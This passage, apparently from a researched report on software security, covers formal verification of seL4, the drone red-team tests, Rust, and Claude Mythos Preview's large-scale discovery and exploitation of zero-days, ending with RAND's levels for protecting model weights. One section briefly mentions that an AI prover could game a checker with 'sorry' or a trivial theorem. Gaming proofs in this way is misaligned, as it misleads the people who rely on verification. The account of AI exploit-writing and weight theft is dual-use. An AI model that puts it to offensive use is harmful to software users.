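| Binary correctness | The machine code does what the C code does | About 2 person-years |

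Integrity took little effort because the team could prove it about the abstract specification and then use refinement to extend the proof to the code. This is harder with confidentiality, because if a specification lets a function return any number, a function that returns someone's password satisfies it. The team had to remove this kind of leeway from seL4's specification and update the earlier proofs to match, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months.

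Students and colleagues who used the kernel had found 16 bugs in the C code before the team began proving it in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or missing checks. In one, the interrupt controller returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of the kernel checked for zero. Many of the bugs could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability. The comparison somewhat understates what testing can find, since student projects aren't a thorough test programme.

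seL4's website states that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is their own account, but it is what one would expect if the proof works.

Writing and proving the kernel cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team starting again with the finished tools could do it for $127 a line, about twice the cost of ordinary engineering. At that rate, 30 million lines, roughly the scale of Linux, would cost $3.8 billion. The real cost would probably be higher, because a larger kernel has more operations that could break each invariant.

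Changing a verified kernel also takes a lot of work. One new feature added less than 5% to the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Small local changes took far less work, and optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to prove. A phone maker that rewrites parts of its system every few weeks would have to keep repeating this work.

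### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The developers assume that the hand-written assembly code is correct and that the hardware works as documented. About 1,200 lines of boot code, which start the kernel, are also outside the proof.

Direct memory access is another gap. A network card or disk controller can write to memory without going through the processor, so the kernel's checks don't apply. A malicious driver could use such a device to overwrite the kernel. The developers therefore require that these devices be absent or have verified drivers. The attackers in Operation Triangulation exploited a similar gap through the iPhone's undocumented registers.

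The confidentiality proof presented by NICTA (2013) also assumes that direct memory access is switched off and that devices send no interrupts, which is a severe restriction for a computer that has to communicate with anything. It does not cover what a program can learn from how long operations take.

A complete system also needs far more software than the kernel. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that complex parts such as memory management are outside seL4, so the proof doesn't cover them.

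### The attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid professional hackers to attack vehicles that used seL4. The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), began with a hobbyist quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The project covering the two aircraft cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld.

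The attackers, known as the red team, first took over both aircraft in their original form. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that they got into the quadcopter through its video camera, replaced the encryption keys and flew the craft to their own base. In 2013 the red team gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers and their partners. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

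The engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer, which handles the radio and the camera. A separate flight computer flies the aircraft. On the quadcopter, they put the camera software and the Wi-Fi link into a copy of Linux running in its own partition on seL4. That partition could exchange messages only with a small encryption component. Only that component held the keys, and it passed commands to the flight computer only if they came from the ground station. An attacker who took over Linux would still have no access to the keys or the flight controls.

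The red team, from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, had more information than most real attackers. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) states that it received the design documents, the source code and the finished programs. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that the team spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed, and that when DARPA then gave it control of the camera's partition, it couldn't get out.

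In February 2017 the helicopter flew with people on board during a cyberattack. The attack came from rogue camera software and a virus on the USB stick that normally stores flight data. It compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the flight. Hackers at the DEF CON conference later attacked the quadcopter and also failed.

These are good results, because the same kind of attackers had easily taken over the original aircraft. But DARPA overstates what a proof shows when it writes that a proof of correct behaviour "implies someone cannot hack it". *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools don't yet prove the security of a whole system. The helicopter's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer isolated it from outside contact.

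The rules also excluded some attacks. Cofer and colleagues assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, so an attacker who stole that user's identity would succeed. They also assumed that nobody could prevent radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS didn't consider seemingly harmless commands that make a drone fail. Six weeks is also short compared with the years a state may be willing to wait.

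The design suited these aircraft because flying and filming are separate tasks. A spy who wanted only the camera's pictures would have needed only the camera's partition. On a phone, the messages an agency wants are in the same complicated app that receives data from strangers. A proven kernel would stop an attacker who took over that app from reaching other apps, but he might already have the messages he wanted.

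### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three other systems with machine-checked proofs. These were distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or provide a service. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced wrong results.

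A mailing-list post by Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the paper, which reports bugs in the specifications, in the unverified code that connects the proven part to the operating system, and in tools such as those used for verification. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proven protocols and found none.

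A specification can be wrong because it requires too little. If a payment server's specification requires it to carry out every request but doesn't forbid carrying out a request more than once, a server that pays twice for one request still meets the specification. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, uses the same ambiguity as an example.

Proven code has also done well in tests of other software. Researchers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. In its proven middle part, they found none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested. An attacker facing a verified system should therefore ignore the proven code and start with the developers' list of assumptions.

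### Flaws in the processor

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on an assumption that nearly all software had relied on. To save time, a processor may predict that the caption is short enough, because the last thousand were, and begin copying it before it has finished comparing the caption's length with 200. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

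A Spectre attack uses those traces to steal data. The attacker gets the victim's program to read a secret byte during a wrong guess and then to load data from one of 256 places in memory, chosen by the byte's value. The processor discards the result, but the data from that place remains in the cache. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte's value. Meltdown used similar traces to read the kernel's memory from an ordinary program, mainly on Intel processors.

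A proof of the copying function would remain valid, because it concerns only the results that the processor keeps. seL4's integrity proof is unaffected, since neither attack changes any data. Its confidentiality proof is still correct, but it covers only the ways of leaking information that the developers included in their hardware model, and seL4's list of assumptions states that this model is incomplete. This is a serious gap for a system that protects secrets from an intelligence agency. Software can't fully close it on processors that lack instructions for clearing all of their internal state, though keeping the secret and the untrusted program on separate computers removes this route.

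### Thompson's compiler

In 1984, Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described an attack that can't be found by reading source code. He modified a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, so that it added a secret password when it compiled the Unix login program. He then made a second change, which caused the compiler to add both changes to any new version of itself that it compiled. After that, he could delete both changes from the compiler's source, and every new version would still add the back door. Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they didn't write entirely themselves.

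seL4's binary proof is a partial answer. The blog microkerneldude explains that a tool converts both the C code and the finished machine code into a common form to compare them. If a compiler had added a back door to the kernel, the two would no longer match. The developers then don't have to trust the compiler, at least on the processors for which this proof exists.

Anyone relying on the proofs must trust the tools that check them, and those tools run on ordinary computers. A separate, much simpler program can recheck the main proof, which reduces this risk because an attacker would need to corrupt both. It would be easier to attack something the proof assumes is correct, for example by altering the chip or the software that loads the kernel.

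An attacker could also corrupt the specification. If Juniper had formally verified its random-number generator against the published Dual_EC_DRBG standard, the proof would have succeeded, because the suspected back door is in the standard itself. The intruder who replaced Juniper's constant could have made the same change in the specification, and the proof would still have succeeded.

### Memory-safe languages

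Most software makers can't afford proofs like seL4's, but they can choose a language that rules out memory errors, such as Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory, and the finished program checks as it runs that any position it uses in a list is within that list. A Rust version of the photo viewer would stop when the caption got too long instead of overwriting the data next to it. Programmers can turn off some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

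Google has been writing new parts of Android in Rust for several years. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that in 2025 they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. He also found that Android developers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and withdrew medium and large Rust changes only a quarter as often. Using Rust for new code does not seem to have slowed Google's developers.

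Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. With only one case, the 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.1 per million, which is still roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A bigger problem for the comparison is that people have searched the C and C++ code for much longer, so the gap may narrow as they examine the Rust code.

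The one flaw was in unsafe code in an image decoder, and it was the same kind of error as the overlong caption. Decoders are also where Rust may help most against spyware. Both attacks on the iPhone in the previous section started in old decoding code. Google has switched to Rust for the code that reads PNG images and web fonts in Chromium, the basis of its Chrome browser.

Rust offers much less protection against flaws other than memory errors. Most of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025 were of these other kinds, so eliminating memory errors would not have prevented them. A proof can detect a missing permission check if the specification requires the check, but Rust can't. A reasonable approach is to write most new code in a memory-safe language and save proofs for the small parts on which everything else depends.

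### Proofs written by AI

People wrote nearly all of seL4's proofs by hand, and researchers are now trying to get AI to do that work. AI often makes mistakes, but these matter less in proofs than in ordinary code, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small language model on explanations of individual steps in seL4's existing proofs. The model proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs were not in its training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by OpenAI's GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. The new model is small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers, without paying for a commercial model or sending secret code to one.

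Proving half of the theorems is much less than half of the work, because people had already divided the kernel's proof into these theorems and the researchers supplied the relevant definitions and earlier results with each one. Other models have failed on simple cases. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that experts had proved in three steps. The models' attempts kept failing, even after the researchers showed them the checker's error messages.

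General programming agents may already be better at this. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole theorems to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running the Opus 4.7 model. The tool wasn't designed for proofs, and the researchers didn't prescribe a strategy. They report better results than those of earlier systems that did prescribe one. They used a different proof checker from seL4's, so the results don't show how many of the kernel's theorems the tool could prove.

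The labor spent on the original project shows how much money AI could save. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 of the 22.7 person-years spent on the kernel and its correctness proof, so an AI that did half of the proving would have cut the total by about a quarter. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team repeating the work with the finished tools would need about 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof, compared with about 4 for ordinary engineering. AI would have to do about two-thirds of that proof to close the gap, not counting the cost of running it.

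People would still have to check the specification, because a proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving. An AI asked to verify the caption function could prove that it always returns 0 or 1, which is true but useless. It could also skip a difficult step with "sorry", a command that makes the checker accept a statement without proof. This is easy to detect, and Zhang and colleagues counted any such proof as a failure. A weak specification is harder to detect because someone has to notice what is missing.

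Getting seL4's abstract specification right is a much smaller task than writing the proofs. The specification took about four person-months to write. Readers also don't have to find every mistake in it by eye, because the team proved short statements about it, such as that no program can change data without permission. These statements are far easier to check than the whole specification, but they protect only against the dangers that somebody thought to include.

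If proofs took little work to produce, developers would also have to decide what to verify first. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a forum post, recommends starting with the software behind banking, energy and private messaging rather than having AI generate verified replacements for popular open-source programs wholesale. That is sound advice, because a verified replacement protects nobody until people install it, and AI systems that search for flaws can already examine the old version.

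## Claude Mythos Preview and the mass discovery of flaws

Claude Mythos Preview, which helped Calif get past Apple's memory protection, is a general-purpose language model built by Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided not to release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme Anthropic started instead, to let defenders use the model first. Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies got access, as did more than 40 organisations that maintain important software.

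Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for hacking and that the skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. If that is right, other developers' models will acquire the same skill as they improve.

### How the search works

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and give the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It tries something else if the test fails, and when a test succeeds, it writes a report with an input that triggers the flaw.

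The model first rates every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and code that reads data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, so that they don't all find the same flaw. In the photo viewer, the code that copies the caption would get a high rating. A copy working on that code might find that nothing checks the caption's length, make a photo with a 5,000-character caption and watch the viewer crash. Finally, another copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

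Memory errors suit this method because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them as the program runs, which makes it possible to rule out errors the model has only imagined. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all of them were real. No comparable tool detects when a program skips a permission check, so somebody has to judge whether the program's behaviour is wrong.

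Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. Anthropic had it try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs scripts from websites, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment, and in 29 more attempts it gained partial control of the processor. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, and the exploits ran in a stand-alone copy of the engine, so an attacker would still have needed a way out of the browser's sandbox. But Carlini and colleagues also report a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

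The model doesn't need an expert to direct it, either. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

### Flaws that people had missed for decades

The oldest flaw that Anthropic described in April had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, the operating system that Ozment studied. It was in the code for TCP, the protocol that computers use to exchange most internet data. TCP numbers each byte it sends. If some bytes get lost, the receiver can report which later ones have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps.

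OpenBSD checked the end of the range that the receiver reported but not the start. The missing check was usually harmless, but it became dangerous because TCP's numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round. On a clock face, 8 is five hours before 1 and also five hours after 3. In the same way, an attacker could choose a start that counted as both before the only gap on the list and after all the data received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the gap, tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed.

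A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, involved a similar collision. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean that a block doesn't belong to any slice yet. FFmpeg didn't limit the number of slices, so a frame with 65,536 of them could contain a real slice numbered 65,535. The decoder would then treat an empty position as part of that slice and write outside its memory.

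Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that alters files at random is very unlikely to produce 65,536. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010, the kind of change RAND's study described.

An intelligence agency would have had little use for the OpenBSD flaw, which only crashes a machine, or the FFmpeg flaw, which Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to exploit. A flaw in the FreeBSD operating system would have interested an agency much more, since it let anyone who could reach a file server over the network take full control of it. The model also found a memory error in a program that isolates cloud customers' systems from one another. The program is written in a memory-safe language, but the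 error was in one of the unsafe operations such programs can't avoid. The model couldn't turn this error into a working exploit.

The search was cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, an average of less than $500 each if there were 40. Peter Williams's cheapest contract with the broker Operation Zero was for about $240,000, but that price was for tested exploit code, while most of Anthropic's findings are only bugs that might be exploitable.

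### From 23,019 findings to 75 patches

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the company's partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. It gives fuller figures for Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Findings in open-source software to 22 May 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All findings by the model | 23,019 |
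| Findings the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Findings in that group that people checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical findings reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patches for those findings | 75 |

Six security firms did most of the checking. Anthropic applied the 62.4% share of checked findings confirmed as serious to all 6,202 findings, and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked findings are as likely to be serious as the checked ones, which may be optimistic because Anthropic sends the findings that look most severe for checking first. The model also exaggerated severity more than Anthropic had suggested in April, when its contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports.

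The last two rows don't follow strictly from the ones above. The 530 include findings that nobody had checked, because some maintainers of open-source programs asked to receive everything at once. Others asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Anthropic expected the number of patches to rise, since most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed for a fix. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

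Later totals cover all severities, so they need a different starting point. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published new figures in November.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
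| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight reported findings by November. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%). However, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure.

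Human checking couldn't keep up with the discovery of flaws. On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This moves the checking to people who know the code better than any outside firm, but who often do it unpaid.

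### The case against the claims

Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the models. Before releasing the full report on a flaw, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the report's text. Once the report is out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed, but this doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared the claims with public records since April. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he attributed 442 CVE records, the standard entries for known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. That was about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442. Anthropic's ledger of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed, compared with 629 in its summary. The ledger withholds most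 details until the time allowed for a fix has passed, which may explain part of the gap.

Garrity's numbers are good evidence that Glasswing had fixed much less than its launch suggested. The small number of exploited flaws is weaker evidence that the model isn't dangerous, because the project aims to get flaws fixed before attackers find them. Anthropic labels findings as duplicates when two of its own turn out to be the same bug, so Garrity is mistaken to treat the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws.

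Mozilla's results are also disputed. Anthropic wrote that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find for Firefox 148. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, a sceptical blog post, found only three CVE records for Firefox 150 that credit Claude. But there can be far fewer records than bugs, as the 112 bugs that Anthropic had reported earlier led to only 22 records. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* confirms that the number of fixes was unprecedented, but also credits other AI models.

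The most informative outside test comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code for the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The scan listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026). Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, since other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He added that results might differ for other software.

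In November curl's maintainers received 45 more vulnerability reports, this time from OSS Scanner. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they classed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the vulnerability count. Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model the scanner uses, so this isn't strictly a test of Mythos Preview.

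Stenberg's complaint is more about severity than accuracy, since 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. Weeks earlier, in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) had rejected calls to disregard reports made with AI, because they are typically correct and ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed. Curl is also unusual in that people and AI tools had searched it so thoroughly that few serious flaws may have been left.

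Critics also object that the model may partly remember its discoveries. Carlini and colleagues argue that a zero-day can't have been in the training data, because nobody knew about it. Critics answer that the FreeBSD flaw is nearly the same as one in MIT's Kerberos, a login system, and that programmers fixed the Kerberos flaw in almost the same way in 2007. Both points can be right, since the model could have learned the old mistake and recognised it in code where nobody else had. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* also objects that Claude wrote an exploit from a public advisory, for a system without modern protections. It reports Carlini's reply that Mythos Preview had found the flaw independently.

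Recognising old mistakes is very useful to an attacker, though less impressive than inventing a new kind of attack, because programmers often copy code or repeat each other's errors. A human researcher who reads about a flaw in one product will look for it in similar ones, and the model can do this across thousands of projects.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, provides evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's counting. The institute found that the model performed significantly better than earlier models in simulated attacks with many steps. It also found that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

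### Criminals, spies and the NSA

Attackers have started using AI other than Mythos Preview to build exploits. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use the exploit on a large scale to get around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), mistakes in how the group set up the exploit probably hindered the group, and Google told the tool's maker, which released a patch.

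Google had high confidence that AI had helped because the code looked like a model's work, with textbook formatting, long help messages and an invented severity score. An attacker could easily remove such signs, so the first case Google found may not have been the first. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the same Google report describes groups working for China, North Korea and Russia that use AI for vulnerability research.

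By September Google had data on the wider trend, which showed that disclosures doubled between January and July. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover. If Garrity's count is roughly right, Mythos Preview can't account for much of the rise, and most of any increase due to AI must have come from people using other tools.

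According to press reports, the NSA uses Mythos for hacking. Anthropic disclosed in April that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. If the reports are right, the NSA and software makers are using the same model to search for flaws, the NSA to exploit them and the software makers to fix them. That would make them more likely to find the same flaws.

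OpenAI, a main competitor of Anthropic, rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days and develop working exploits of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

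Anthropic has loosened its restrictions gradually. In August it let business customers see what a newer model, Mythos 5, found in their code, though they could not use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Since October, security professionals it has vetted have been able to apply for three levels of access. Such restrictions slow criminals who would otherwise use the best models, but they do little against a state that can build or steal a model.

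### Will AI empty the stockpiles or refill them?

The argument that AI will empty stockpiles starts with rediscovery. RAND estimated that a secret flaw lasts 6.9 years on average, but it studied people searching by hand and with older tools. Stenberg and Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, have now seen different people report the same flaw several days running, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Tarreau and other maintainers are giving up embargoes, which keep a flaw secret while they prepare a patch, because someone else with a common tool may publish it the next day.

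Agencies can use the same tools to replace what they lose. With RAND's average life, an agency that adds five flaws a year ends up with a stockpile of about 35. Suppose AI makes others find each flaw ten times as fast, cutting the average life to 0.69 years. The stockpile then shrinks to

5 × 0.69 ≈ 3.5 flaws.

If AI also lets the agency add ten times as many, it returns to

50 × 0.69 ≈ 35 flaws.

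The agency has as many flaws as before, but each now lasts about eight months instead of seven years. A spy agency would have to keep replacing its exploits without being noticed, so the change would matter more to it than to the police, who may need to open one phone next week. Shorter lifespans would also hurt governments that buy a few expensive exploits and can't produce their own.

Curl offers some evidence that serious flaws are sparse enough for careful maintainers to eliminate. After hundreds of fixes, the 45 findings in November included nothing worse than a low-severity vulnerability. But a clean scan doesn't mean that a program has no flaws left. In August, neither Mythos nor OpenAI's tool found anything more in curl, yet Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that his company's competing system found six vulnerabilities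 within days. Fort has a product to sell, though the six CVE records are public. An agency that searches differently from the maker could still find flaws that the maker's tool misses.

Finding a flaw removes it from a stockpile only if the software's maker learns of it and fixes it. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, and the company had reported 1,862 findings after such a review. Up to about 4,100 confirmed findings were therefore still unreported, although some were duplicates or not worth fixing, and Anthropic may have reported others directly to the makers. By comparison, Healey estimated that the American government's whole stockpile numbered in the dozens. Most of the unreported flaws have no exploit, and few would interest an agency, but a thief who copied the list could pick out the most useful ones and have a model write exploits for them.

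The American clearinghouse Gold Eagle could help with this bottleneck by merging duplicate reports and sending maintainers the dangerous flaws first. But if intelligence agencies could read the submissions, they would learn of flaws early, much as the Chinese state does under China's reporting rule. A rule barring agencies from using those flaws would make companies more willing to submit them.

Users still have to install the patches. The criminals who used Coruna attacked phones that were about two years behind on updates, and WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft's patch. Such delays are more dangerous now that Mythos Preview can also turn n-days into working exploits, perhaps before most users have updated. More frequent patches could therefore leave slow organisations worse off for a while, because attackers can learn from each patch about a flaw that those organisations still have.

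Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the end, as they did from fuzzers, because makers can search new code before releasing it. Google executive deSouza (2026) agrees in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, but expects a risky period first. Anthropic and Google both sell tools for defenders, but the argument is sound for products whose makers search constantly and update customers automatically, such as browsers and new phones. Stockpiled flaws in those products should become scarcer and shorter-lived.

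Using AI to find and fix flaws doesn't work for a firewall whose maker has gone out of business or a factory controller that nobody dares to restart. An agency can use AI to search such products as easily as it can search a browser, since Carlini and colleagues also used Claude Mythos Preview on software without source code. If nobody else is looking for the flaws or installing fixes, AI only adds to the agency's stockpile. In Google's figures for 2025, a record share of zero-days was in organisations' equipment, and agencies have even more reason to search there as browsers and phones become more secure.

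## RAND's security levels for AI model weights

A state that can't get access to a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview can try to steal it. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) sets out what a company would have to do to protect its weights from different kinds of attackers, up to the most capable states.

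### Why a state would want the weights

Training a leading model costs far more than running it, and a thief pays only the running costs. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that about 750 words of output cost less than half a cent.

A thief can also run the model without the developer's supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards are in the weights, where a thief can remove them. A state with a stolen copy of Mythos Preview could use it to search for zero-days, and Anthropic could not see or block the searches.

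The incentive to steal a model grows as models take over AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect a laboratory near that point to get more value from its model's research than from selling access to the model. A state that stole such a model could use it to do its own AI research.

A software maker can patch a leaked zero-day, but an AI developer has no similar remedy for stolen weights, because the copy runs on the thief's computers without contacting the developer. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known case of weight theft that was both confirmed and public as of December 2025, so it evidently doesn't count those leaks. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many national-security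 experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
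| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

Leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to one in which 1,000 experts work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

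Layers count as independent only if each would still hold after an attacker had completely broken all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails the test. The iPhone's kernel and the protection around its memory would not count as two independent layers, because both depended on the same chip.

### Where zero-days fit among the routes

RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine groups.

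| Group | Routes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | A zero-day or an n-day |
| Using someone's credentials | 4 | A deceptive email to an employee |
| Breaking the access controls | 4 | A planted back door |
| Going around the security system | 3 | A less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training another model on the model's answers |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Signals that leak from equipment |
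| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment or services |
| People | 5 | Bribery or extortion |

Only two of the 38 attack routes explicitly involve zero-days: finding or buying individual ones, and having access to them in large numbers. One of RAND's examples of large-scale access is China's rule that companies must report flaws to the state. This second route matters more than its place in the list suggests, because an attacker with two zero-days might break into a server and then set off the monitoring software, while an attacker with 50 can probably break the monitoring software too. This is why RAND wants so many layers of defense at the top security levels.

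The experts disagreed widely about how feasible it is to have many zero-days, but generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. RAND also warns against using the market price of an exploit as the cost of an attack, because a state that already has the exploit can use it again for much less.

Eight routes to stealing the weights are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered them. Spending more to defend against one group of routes doesn't make up for neglecting another, since a company could remove every flaw from its software and still lose the weights to a bribed engineer.

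### What the top level demands

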